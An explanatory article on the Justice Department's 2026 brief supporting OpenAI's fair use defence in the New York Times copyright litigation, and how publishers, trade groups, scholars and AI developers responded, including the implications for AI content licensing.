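# What the Justice Department's OpenAI fair use brief means for publishers and AI content licensing

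## What did the Justice Department file, and in what dispute?

On 1 September 2026 the United States Department of Justice told a federal court in New York that AI developers may generally train language models on copyrighted text without the owners' permission. It did so in a statement of interest ("the brief" from here on), a filing in which the US government comments on a lawsuit it is not a party to. The court does not have to follow the brief. In the lawsuit, The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest financial backer. The publishers want payment for the articles used to train the companies' models. OpenAI and Microsoft say they owe nothing because the copying was fair use, the US rule that some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work are not infringement. Some publishers also sell licences to AI companies,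 including OpenAI, so the court's decision on fair use will affect what those licences are worth.

### The lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, after months of talks had failed. Its *Complaint* (2023) alleged that the companies had copied millions of Times articles to build their models, and had given Times material particular emphasis. It also alleged that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot) could recite Times articles word for word or summarise them closely. The newspaper objected, too, to Microsoft's use of the Bing search index to answer users' questions with excerpts and summaries far longer than a search engine would show. The Times said all this cost it revenue from subscriptions, advertising, affiliate links and licensing.

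OpenAI gives a different account of the talks in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, its running commentary on the case. The company says the discussions were in good faith and that it learned of the suit by reading the Times.

The newspaper named no specific sum, as DW's *ChatGPT* reported, but its lawyers wrote of "billions of dollars" in damages. It also asked for an injunction against unauthorised use and the destruction of all models and training sets that incorporate Times works, according to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that is itself suing OpenAI. Part of the money would come as statutory damages, which a court can award for each infringed work without proof of what the owner lost, so the method of counting works could greatly change the total. The publishers want each article counted separately, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the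 court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of works they assert at 10.8 million.

Other news organisations sued after the Times, including MediaNews Group newspapers such as the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting (ABC News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). The Intercept, an online investigative outlet, sued in February 2024 with narrower claims. A judge dismissed all its claims against Microsoft and left one against OpenAI, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to the outlet's own report (Hurowitz, *Trump Admin Tells Court*, 2026). The Act prohibits removing copyright information from a work, such as the author's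 name or the terms of use. Raw Story, another online outlet, lost a similar case in November 2024 because the judge found no specific, real harm.

These suits began as separate cases, and book authors had brought their own in New York and California. In April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges that can move related lawsuits to a single court, combined twelve of the cases for pretrial proceedings. OpenAI had asked for them to be combined in Northern California, but the panel assigned them to Judge Sidney Stein in New York, where eight were already pending. The panel's *Transfer Order* (2025) records that most plaintiffs objected that their claims were too different to combine. The book authors had sued over OpenAI's training on their books, while the Times and the other newspapers had sued over both training and the chatbots' output. The panel found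 the factual questions about how OpenAI trained its models similar enough to handle together.

Judge Stein has since let the infringement claims of the Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting go ahead but dismissed several of their Digital Millennium Copyright Act claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk*. OpenAI lists two more orders, dated 6 August 2026, dismissing claims in the Times and Ziff Davis cases. The main unresolved question is fair use.

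### Fair use, and what a developer does with an article

Courts judge fair use case by case on four factors. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether the copier does something new with the work, which lawyers call a transformative use. The second is the nature of the copied work, since factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction. The third is the amount taken relative to the whole work. The fourth is the effect on the original's market or value. Courts weigh the four factors together and may consider others.

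On the amount taken, the news plaintiffs can simply point out that the defendants copied whole articles. The parties disagree mostly about the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, and the answer to those questions can depend on which act of copying a court is considering. A developer may handle a news article in four ways.

Acquisition means getting a copy, whether by scraping a public web page, buying access or downloading from a pirate site. It can be unlawful even when the later use is lawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 California case about books, the judge accepted training as fair use but separately assessed whether the company could lawfully keep a library of pirated copies.

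The next step is training, which the parties described to the judicial panel roughly as follows. The developer stores encoded copies of the works and repeatedly passes them through the model with some words masked out. Each time, it adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model predicts the missing words more accurately. These parameters are what the developer keeps and uses. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had about 1.76 trillion of them, according to the parties.

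Retrieval happens after training, when a user asks a question and the system fetches a current page to answer it. The model may never have trained on that page. The news plaintiffs challenge retrieval separately, arguing that it delivers news to readers just as the original article does. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, addressed both training and retrieval in a proposed amicus brief of 29 October supporting neither side. The foundation agreed that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not.

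Output is the text the user sees, and it can infringe copyright even if the training did not. How often ChatGPT copies its sources is in dispute. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That figure comes from one party's expert and excludes the close summaries to which the Times also objects. Still, if it is roughly right, word-for-word copying is rare in ordinary use, and the publishers' case has to rest mainly on something else.

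### The filing

The Justice Department filed its statement of interest late on the evening of Tuesday 1 September. It did not need Judge Stein's permission, because a federal statute lets the department look after the interests of the United States in any pending lawsuit. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* gives the length as 19 pages and lists three senior signatories: Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward Jr., Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate and Senior Counsel Michael Weisbuch. (Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, gives the length as 20 pages.) No career antitrust attorneys signed it, which Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, contrast with many other statements of interest. The law professor Matthew Sag, who has filed in the case in favour of fair use, wrote that with such signatures it did not feel like a routine submission.

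Dozens of copyright suits against AI companies were already pending when the Justice Department filed its brief. The filing was apparently the first time the US government had taken a position in the dispute over AI training, according to a Reuters report carried in Insurance Journal, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

On 4 September, three days after the department's filing, the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft made their main arguments in motions for summary judgment, asking the judge to rule on the written record, without a trial, where no material fact is in dispute. The department's lawyers addressed the newspaper's claims specifically but wrote that their reasoning also applied to the book authors' cases. Judge Stein's schedule allowed replies until 6 November and set no hearing date. As of 2 November, the ruling was still pending.

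### The government's argument

The department's legal argument starts with training, which it called "exceedingly transformative". The lawyers argued that a newspaper publishes an article to inform or entertain readers, while a developer turns it into numbers from which a model learns statistical relationships among words, so that it can translate, edit or draft something new. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) gives the fullest account of the precedents. The main one is *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that Google had made fair use of another company's software code, copied exactly, because it let programmers apply their existing skills in a new smartphone system. The department reasoned that copying text to teach a model how language works is at least as transformative. The lawyers also cited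 *Authors Guild v. Google*, a ruling of the federal appeals court above Judge Stein's, to argue that copying entire works can be fair when it is a step towards a new technical function. They gave OpenAI's commercial motive little weight, arguing that such a motive matters less the more transformative a use is.

According to Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*, the Justice Department argued in a footnote that two fair use factors, the nature of the works and the amount copied, favour OpenAI because training does not offer the public the copied works as competing substitutes.

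Little of this is new. Sag points out that similar reasoning had already prevailed in cases about search engines and plagiarism detection, where a company had to copy text to analyse it but did not pass the text on. The department also quoted the two federal judges who ruled on AI training in 2025, in *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both of whom found it highly transformative. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) summarises the Times's response, which is that the plaintiffs in those California cases had not shown that AI outputs competed with their works, and that a New York judge must follow the Supreme Court and his own appeals court before trial judges elsewhere. The Times is plainly right about which courts the judge must follow, but those courts decided *Google v. Oracle* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, so the point does not dispose of those two cases.

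The department next argued that outputs are a separate question from training. It relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, for the rule that courts must examine each use of a work separately. The department accepted that an output that reconstructs and passes on a protected article might not be transformative. But it denied that such an output could make the earlier training unlawful, and added that a few anomalous outputs could not justify a broad restriction on training. If Judge Stein agrees, the Times will find it hard to win the most drastic remedy it seeks, the destruction of the models.

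Sag, who supports most of the brief, thinks the department drew this line too firmly. He imagines a developer who trains a model on only the Harry Potter novels and sells a system that reliably produces new stories with the same characters, plots and expression. He argues that it would be very artificial to call those stories irrelevant to whether the training was fair. He considers training and output distinct uses, but thinks heavy infringement in normal operation would count against the training as well. ChatGPT is far from that example if OpenAI's figure of 24 in 20 million holds up. But Sag's objection means that the publishers' evidence about outputs can't be set aside, as the government wants, before anyone has looked at how much there is.

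Despite this separation, the brief also addresses outputs. In discussing market effect, the department rejected market dilution, the theory that AI-written works harm authors by competing with them in bulk, even without copying any particular author. Judge Vince Chhabria had set out the theory in *Kadrey*, though he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had argued it badly. The government called his reasoning "deeply flawed" on two grounds. It argued that he had treated training and output as one continuous use, although training by itself shows nothing to the public and so replaces nothing. It also argued that he had overlooked the requirement of substantial similarity. Under that requirement, a text that borrows no protected expression from an article is not a substitute for it merely because it belongs to the same genre. As an example, the lawyers cited the writer Joan Didion, who as a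 teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked. By Judge Chhabria's logic, they wrote, she would have owed Hemingway something whenever she published.

So the department relied on *Kadrey* for the first factor and rejected it on the fourth. Those positions are compatible, but the law is clearly unsettled when one of the two rulings most helpful to OpenAI on training also contains the theory most dangerous to it. The department also disagreed with the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. She had endorsed dilution in a May 2025 report, and the department's lawyers told the court that her view deserved no deference.

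The brief also makes a policy argument, which appears on its first four pages, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases. The department argued that the United States needs a strong AI industry for its security and prosperity, and that compulsory licence fees would put American developers at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. It said fees would also hurt competition at home, since perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and would act mainly as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It said the public benefits of language models "far outweigh any competitive harm". It also noted that the Times's own journalists reportedly use AI.

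The administration had already stated in March 2026, in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, that training on copyrighted material does not in itself break copyright law. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that this policy became a position in litigation in September.

Finally, the department wrote that Congress should decide whether AI is different enough to warrant new copyright rules, so a judge applying current law should not create a general duty to pay for training. Congress could still create one. The department's lawyers also referred to a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that recommended lawmakers set up certain licensing schemes.

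### Concessions and gaps

The government supported only the use of works during training. It took no position on how developers acquire and store their copies, or on whether training on pirated material can be fair. Its main argument also does not cover retrieval, which is not part of training. The government's lawyers added that they were not claiming it had authorised what OpenAI and Microsoft did.

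In footnote 13, the department also took "no position" on whether a licensing regime would be financially or logistically feasible. This fits poorly with the main text, which warns that fees would leave the field to a few giants. That warning depends on what licences would cost and who could pay. It may be right, but the brief offers it as a prediction, without evidence on either point.

The department also acknowledged in the footnote that publishers already license access to their paywalled and proprietary content. Waldvogel (2026) notes in *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit* that the Associated Press has a paid agreement that lets OpenAI train on its stories. The government did not ask the court to disturb such contracts; it objects to a judge imposing a duty to license. Access concerns how a developer acquires articles, so even if Judge Stein accepts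 everything the department wrote about training, a developer still needs a lawful way to get paywalled articles, and a publisher can charge for that. For articles that anyone can open on the public web, the brief gives developers a reason to think they need not pay for training at all.

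## How did news publishers and media trade groups respond?

The New York Times responded on 2 September, the day after the filing. Its spokesperson, Graham James, said the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the American creators whose work the companies had stolen, the Associated Press reported. James said AI and creators could both thrive if the companies paid fairly for the content behind their products, which he thinks copyright law already requires. He added that letting them take it for free would undermine the human-made work that society and AI both depend on.

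James and the department both present themselves as opponents of big technology companies. The department had warned that licence fees would leave the market for language models to the few companies rich enough to pay them. James sees free training as a gift to those same companies. Which view is closer to the truth depends largely on the size of the fees relative to a developer's other costs, and neither gave a figure.

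The Intercept's lawyer, Matt Topic, also responded on 2 September, in The Intercept's own report on the filing. He said the administration's AI policies were out of step with public scepticism about AI and with a long American tradition of protecting human expression. If the court accepted the government's position, he said, it would cause an "unprecedented, uncompensated transfer of IP rights" from news organisations to technology companies. The Intercept's only remaining claim is over the removal of copyright information, but Topic was speaking about the whole industry.

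The word "transfer" is too strong if taken literally. Under the department's position, publishers would keep their copyrights, their claims over outputs, and the right to charge for access, but they would lose the power to demand a fee for training itself.

### Ziff Davis on whether licensing is practical

The most detailed public reply came from Shah (2026), the head of Ziff Davis, one of the plaintiffs. In *Ziff Davis CEO*, an opinion article that Fortune published on 14 September, Shah addressed the department's claims about business and markets and left the legal arguments to lawyers.

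Vivek Shah questioned the department's claim that a robust AI industry would be "significantly more difficult" to develop if the leading developers had to sign licences. He said publishers and those developers had already announced dozens of agreements, most notably with OpenAI. He also pointed to the footnote on feasibility, in which the department's lawyers acknowledged that both mainstream and independent publishers could make such agreements and had made them.

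Shah added that signing up has become easier. Several services launched in the previous 18 months to handle payments between AI companies and publishers, and he named Cloudflare, Tollbit, Really Simple Licensing and the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of news and magazine publishers. He compared them to ASCAP and BMI, the American organisations that collect fees for songwriters when businesses such as radio stations and bars play their songs. Shah wrote that those systems have benefited both large companies and individual creators, and he argued that this answers the department's fear that licensing would mostly benefit legacy media. He said publishers lack only "willing counterparties".

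Shah is convincing on the mechanics but less so on who gets paid. Digiday reports that the News/Media Alliance's collective licence with Bria, an AI company, lets publishers choose what to include and splits the revenue evenly between Bria and the publisher. But it also reports that only a small percentage of publishers have enough clout to make deals with the big model developers, and that smaller ones struggle to get any compensation. So the existing market looks rather like the one the department warned about. Shah could answer that small publishers go unpaid because developers refuse to deal with them, and that a duty to pay would change this.

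The music comparison is also limited because ASCAP and BMI can collect under laws that already require bars and radio stations to pay for the songs they play. Judge Stein is considering whether the law requires anything similar of AI developers. ASCAP and BMI are good evidence that a payment system could work at scale if the law required AI developers to pay, but they don't show that it does.

Shah conceded that developers in adversary countries would probably not have to pay, but argued that the United States should not stop respecting intellectual property because its adversaries have. He wrote that the objection to licensing was "simply about costs", and that the department had not tried to estimate those costs or compare them with spending on chips, power and data centres. He thought fees to news publishers would be negligible compared with the $750 billion that OpenAI expects to spend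 on computing by 2030.

If the problem is cost and not logistics, the department needs figures to support its warning. Still, Shah has not shown that cost is unimportant. A fee that American developers pay and foreign ones don't puts the Americans at some disadvantage, so much of his argument depends on the fees being small. He also has a stake in the outcome, since his company is suing for the money.

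Finally, he argued that readers will be worse off without a licensing framework. AI companies routinely pay for data they cannot scrape, he wrote, and firms such as Scale AI have raised billions of dollars to supply it. He predicted that publishers will put up more paywalls and other barriers so they can charge AI companies too, and that the open web will shrink as a result. His prediction is consistent with the department's position, which defended training without payment but did not challenge contracts for access. A publisher that believes OpenAI will win therefore has a reason to move its articles behind a barrier.

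Fischer and Flynn reported on 19 September that other publishers had made similar complaints, criticising the department's suggestions that enforcing copyright is too cumbersome and would threaten America's lead over foreign rivals in AI.

### The news plaintiffs' court response

On 28 September the news plaintiffs answered the department in a 21-page filing. Ziff Davis, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting, the Daily News and the Times took part, but the book authors did not join them. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' points.

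News publishers and media trade groups first objected that the department filed its brief three days before the parties' motions for summary judgment, and so without the evidence that the parties submitted. This objection is weaker on whether training is transformative, because the parties largely agree on what training involves and a judge can decide that question without seeing a publisher's financial records. But the department also told Judge Stein that the public benefits of language models "far outweigh any competitive harm", and it could not have weighed the harm to these publishers before they submitted their evidence of it.

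In October, however, Judge Stein struck out some of the plaintiffs' evidence, a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI's lawyers argued that its author had failed to disclose a conflict over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's motion, according to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The study concerned books, so its loss probably matters more to the book authors than to the newspapers.

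The news plaintiffs also complained that the department had not engaged with the Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, including its view on copying from pirate sources. This is a little unfair on market dilution, since the department rejected the Register's conclusion and explained why it thought the theory wrong. But the complaint holds for piracy, because the department took no position on whether training on pirated copies can be fair use.

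The plaintiffs also said that the department had strayed from the White House's March 2026 framework, which encourages licensing. The framework also states that training does not in itself break copyright law, so both sides can cite it in their favor.

The plaintiffs then argued that the court must decide fair use itself, based on the record before it. The department's lawyers had already conceded much of this, acknowledging that the inquiry "hinges on the specific facts and uses at issue in each case", as Albanese reported in September. The two sides disagree over how much a judge can say about training in general before considering those facts.

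Finally, the plaintiffs argued in court that licences already exist and that the fees are small compared with what AI developers spend. Shah had made both points in Fortune two weeks earlier. Existing licences are useful legally as well as rhetorically, because they bear on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Whether lost licensing fees for training count under that factor is a separate dispute.

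Reports differ on how much weight the plaintiffs asked Judge Stein to give the brief, which he is free to discount or disregard entirely. PayAuthors quotes them as saying that it deserves "no weight at all", while MediaPost's *Newspapers* (2026), published on 30 September, quotes them as urging him to give it "little weight". The 21-page filing could contain both phrases, since lawyers often add a milder request in case the judge refuses the stronger one. PayAuthors treats the stronger demand as the main one.

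### The trade groups' amicus briefs

Trade groups that are not suing could address the judge through amicus briefs, in which an outside person or group tries to inform or persuade a court. Albanese counted 52 of them by the deadline of 30 October. Twenty-six supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, described this as a majority for the plaintiffs. By Albanese's count, the plaintiffs had the support of exactly half of all the briefs, or 59 per cent of those that took a side. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Stein approved 56 briefs on 6 November, so a few more evidently came in. The totals give some indication of how widely the industries involved feel the case matters to them, but very little of who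 is right.

The News/Media Alliance filed an amicus brief jointly with the National Newspaper Association, the National Press Photographers Association and ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. The Alliance describes the lawsuits as covering both unlicensed training and the use of articles to power real-time AI answers in its announcement, *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits*, published in Editor and Publisher. Real-time answers depend on retrieval, which the department's main argument does not cover, so the publishers' claims about those answers would survive a ruling for OpenAI on training.

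Digital Content Next, which represents online publishers, and the newspaper association America's Newspapers also filed in support of the plaintiffs. So did a group of local news publishers, unions and advocacy organisations. The group argued in its amicus brief that AI companies' unpaid use of news threatens community journalism, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026).

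The local groups, which speak for small-town papers, asked for the opposite of what the department thought would help independent publishers. Its lawyers had dismissed licence fees as subsidies for old mainstream media and had predicted that language models would help "level the playing field between mainstream and independent publishers", according to Albanese's September report. That argument is easier to make against the Times than against a small-town paper. Still, the groups' support doesn't prove that a duty to pay would help small papers. Given Digiday's account of who gets deals now, those papers would probably need some collective scheme to receive much of the money.

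Book publishers had their own reason to worry about the brief, because two of their recent lawsuits, against Meta and Google, centre on market dilution, the theory that the department had rejected. The Association of American Publishers, the book publishers' trade body, filed an amicus brief with the Copyright Clearance Center, the Independent Book Publishers Association and STM, which represents scientific and medical publishers. The four groups argued that courts undermine the goals of copyright when they excuse unpaid copying from thousands or millions of owners even though licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". They wrote that such rulings replace the negotiated exchange that Congress set up and shift value from the authors and publishers who paid for the work to industries that took none of the risk.

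The argument depends on licensing being practical for so many owners at once. The Copyright Clearance Center sells licences on behalf of many owners, so it knows the subject well and would profit from the result.

The trade groups held this position before the department filed its brief. On 27 August, five days before that filing, the News/Media Alliance joined the Association of American Publishers and STM in an amicus brief in another case, *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, about the alleged use of books in AI training. The groups argued there too that Congress relies on exclusive rights, licensing in the market and voluntary exchange to get creative work made and distributed. The department is a powerful new opponent for them, but its brief doesn't seem to have changed their argument.

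The Copyright Alliance announced its own amicus brief on 29 October in a press release headed "Copyright Alliance Asks Court to Stop Generative AI's Stealing of Creative Works" (Copyright Alliance, 2026). The brief is more careful than the headline. It opposes OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions, but most of the precedents it challenges are ones the department used. It argues that fair use depends on the facts of each case, and that the defendants are trying to extract general rules from decisions that contain none. It says *Google v. Oracle* and *Authors Guild v. Google* differ from AI training, and that the 2025 rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* help the defendants less than they claim.

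The Justice Department and the Copyright Alliance both rely on *Warhol*. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against Andy Warhol's foundation, which had licensed his portrait of Prince to a magazine, largely because the portrait served much the same purpose there as the photograph he had based it on. The department cites the decision to argue that training should be analyzed separately from output. The Copyright Alliance argues that the decision seriously weakened the older fair use rulings on which the defendants rely. The court could accept both readings, analyzing training separately but still finding its purpose less novel than the department says.

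The Copyright Alliance's other main points concern piracy and markets. It says that robust markets for AI training licences exist and that harm to them counts. Its news examples are OpenAI's 2023 agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, and the Times's May 2025 agreement with Amazon. Its other examples involve record companies, the photo agency Getty Images and Princeton University Press. Together, these agreements help to show that AI companies will pay for content in many fields. They are weaker evidence about the price of a newspaper archive, or about whether each buyer was paying for training or for something else.

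The Copyright Alliance says that knowingly taking works from pirate sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, had made a similar case in an article called "You Can't Steal Your Way to Fair Use", published on 28 September, the day of the news plaintiffs' response. The department left the piracy question open, so rights holders can make this argument without contradicting its brief. The argument matters most in the book cases, where the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of copying from pirated sources.

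Support for the plaintiffs also came from outside publishing. Hendrix lists the recording industry's and music publishers' associations, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, both Writers Guilds and the writers' organisation PEN America. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and Jim Albrecht, a former Google news executive, joined amicus briefs on the same side. Fischer (2026) writes in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* that the case has become a proxy fight over the future of the wider creative economy. The Human Consent Foundation and the Hollywood talent agency Creative Artists Agency submitted a brief that formally advocated no outcome. But Hendrix observes that its argument that training licences are workable helps the plaintiffs. The argument also bears directly on the question on which the department took no position.

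The Authors Guild did not need to file an amicus brief because it is a plaintiff in the book authors' cases. In *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, dated 24 November 2026, the Guild called OpenAI's and Microsoft's use of books illegal and told its members that the written arguments were complete. The court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

### Publishers that already sell to AI companies

News publishers have mostly chosen to sign deals with AI companies or sue them, and occasionally both, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. The Times, for example, licenses content to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft. That is consistent with James's statement, in which he objected to the lack of permission and payment, not to AI itself. The Amazon deal also supports the plaintiffs' claim that a licensing market exists.

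The Associated Press and Axel Springer, which signed licensing agreements with OpenAI in 2023, are not among the five organisations that answered the department in September. Axios, which has covered the case closely, discloses that it has one too. A publisher with a contract has less to sue over, so its absence from the lawsuit does not show that it supports the government. It may still want the Times to win, because a developer that can train for free has less reason to renew.

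## How did AI developers and their allies respond?

In its motion of 4 September, Microsoft told Judge Stein that training the model behind Copilot on books and news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. OpenAI (2026) argued in its motion against the news publishers the same day that any use of their articles in pretraining, the long first stage of training, was fair.

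In the book authors' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that it had done little harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026), its lawyers said that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversation logs, or about one in 1.4 million, repeated text from the plaintiffs' books, usually a few dozen words. They also compared ChatGPT's summaries of books to those anyone can read free online. That comparison is weaker for news, because a summary of an article may be all the reader wanted, while a summary of a novel seldom replaces the novel.

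### The 30 October post

On 30 October, the deadline for amicus briefs, OpenAI published a post called "Fair use benefits everyone". The post was mostly excerpts from 20 filings supporting fair use for AI training, ending with the Justice Department's. Rijo reports that OpenAI accused the Times of asking everyone to "ignore a half century of legal history and progress" in pursuit of "an undeserved payday".

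So OpenAI used the government's brief as one endorsement among many. Its running page about the lawsuit now leads with the same theme and lists the company's supporters as authors, journalists, creators, academics, accessibility advocates, legal experts, librarians, economists and business leaders. The page does not mention the government's brief. OpenAI has not explained why, but the Times had already accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies", and support from librarians and musicians rebuts that charge better than support from the Justice Department does.

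The post omitted the total number of briefs, every brief filed for the publishers, and the Wikimedia Foundation's brief for neither side. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that Judge Stein eventually accepted 56 briefs, of which 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight supported neither. Kang takes the count from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that filed on OpenAI's side, so it is unlikely to be biased toward the publishers. OpenAI did describe its selection as excerpts from "some of those submissions" and told readers that the full filings were on the public docket, but someone who read only the post would not learn that more than half of the briefs opposed the company.

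The phrase "undeserved payday" assumes that training is fair use, which is the question before the court. The Times is owed nothing for training if it is fair use, but the law provides damages if it is infringement. OpenAI adds on its litigation page that the newspaper's business is "healthier than ever" and that the Times used OpenAI's technology for a Pulitzer-winning story. Neither point does much to help OpenAI's case, because a profitable newspaper keeps its copyrights and a customer can use a product while objecting to how the company made it.

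OpenAI also points to its partnerships with more than 20 publications, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast and News Corp, and to a programme announced in September 2026 to support Ukrainian news publishers. It presents itself as a friend of journalism, helping newsrooms through tools and agreements that it chooses, whereas The Times wants payment as a right. A publisher that depends on OpenAI's goodwill is in a weaker position than one that can sue, even if both currently have contracts.

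### Other developers and investors

Midjourney and Runway, which develop AI image and video generators, filed in support of OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither is on Rijo's list of the filers quoted in OpenAI's post. Some AI startups sided with the authors and publishers instead, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A startup that has already paid for its training data, for example, would gain little from a ruling that lets its rivals get theirs for free.

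Hendrix's list of prominent filers includes no brief from Google, Meta or Anthropic under its own name, though all three have an interest in the result. Meta and Anthropic have already argued for fair use in their own cases, and Google and Meta have long belonged to trade associations that filed briefs in this one, so the companies' absence from the list is weak evidence of their views.

Investors were divided, at least in their formal positions. Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, supported the defendants, while the venture capitalist Michael Moritz joined a brief supporting neither party.

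### Why other groups supported OpenAI

The industry groups argued mainly that training analyses text instead of republishing it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which filed with the trade groups NetChoice and TechNet, called training "among the most clearly transformative uses" that a court has had to evaluate. Chamber of Progress filed with the Abundance Institute and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. Engine, which lobbies for startups, filed with the Developers Alliance.

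The department's brief gave the industry a powerful ally, but some of these groups had chosen their side before the department filed it. In August, CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice's *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association* (2026) backed the defendants' motion for summary judgment in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, where the publishers' trade groups took the other side.

Libraries and disability groups have a different interest. The American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and the American Council of the Blind filed a joint brief with two industry groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Alliance. Libraries have relied on fair use to scan books. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the federal appeals court in New York allowed university libraries to keep digital copies for searching and for use by readers with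 print disabilities. If Judge Stein ruled that copying whole works for a new technical purpose is generally unfair, libraries would have reason to worry about their own projects. He could probably avoid threatening those projects by distinguishing nonprofit libraries from companies that sell chatbots, though even a narrow ruling can worry cautious institutions.

The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also supported the defendants, as did Authors Alliance, a writers' organisation that favours broad fair use. EFF and Authors Alliance concentrated on the market dilution theory. Kang, who wrote her account for Authors Alliance, reports that at least 44 of the 56 briefs addressed it. EFF argues, for example, that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep romances written with AI off the market if readers choose them and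 they copy nothing protected. EFF had also supported the defendants in *Mosaic*, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026).

Authors Alliance worried that if courts accepted dilution only for AI, the theory could later be used against human authors, since "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". An author who learned from other people's thrillers and then wrote twenty of her own might face the same claim.

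Creative workers' unions replied by quoting an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that as the models improved, writers of genre fiction would worry more about "us substituting for them on Amazon". This is good evidence that OpenAI expected to compete with authors. But EFF and Authors Alliance argue that copyright does not protect anyone against such competition, and the unions have to win that legal point before the quotation can help them much. News publishers probably have less at stake in this argument than novelists do, since they mostly complain that ChatGPT uses their reporting to answer questions.

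Several scholars made similar arguments, but their agreement with the government is not entirely independent. Sag noted that the department had relied on an article by the law professor Edward Lee for the point that competition within a genre is not a copyright injury. Lee then filed his own brief with another law professor, Rebecca Tushnet, and OpenAI quoted from both that brief and the government's. Some individual writers also sided with OpenAI, including Kevin Kelly and the Pulitzer-winning journalist Ron Suskind.

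### Support with reservations

Matthew Sag called the government's filing "a huge victory for OpenAI" and for the wider AI industry. He filed his own amicus brief on 29 October. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, he pointed out that Judge Stein's ruling will be the first anywhere to address news publishers' claims about training. OpenAI quoted Sag in its post, but Sag (2026) told the court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that he supported neither party and had no direct interest in the outcome.

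Most of his brief nevertheless favours OpenAI. He argues that training was highly transformative, that its commercial purpose is essentially irrelevant, and that the plaintiffs' theories of harm, including lost licence fees, fail. In line with his earlier criticism of the department, he would judge how transformative the training was partly by what the model produces "under realistic conditions". The publishers could then use their evidence of copying, and OpenAI could answer with its figures on how rarely ChatGPT copies anything in ordinary use.

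Sag also accepts that lawful access may matter to the fourth factor, the effect on the market, "in appropriate circumstances". This could help a publisher with a paywall. If a developer got the articles without paying for access, the publisher has lost an ordinary sale and can show market harm without any theory about a market for training.

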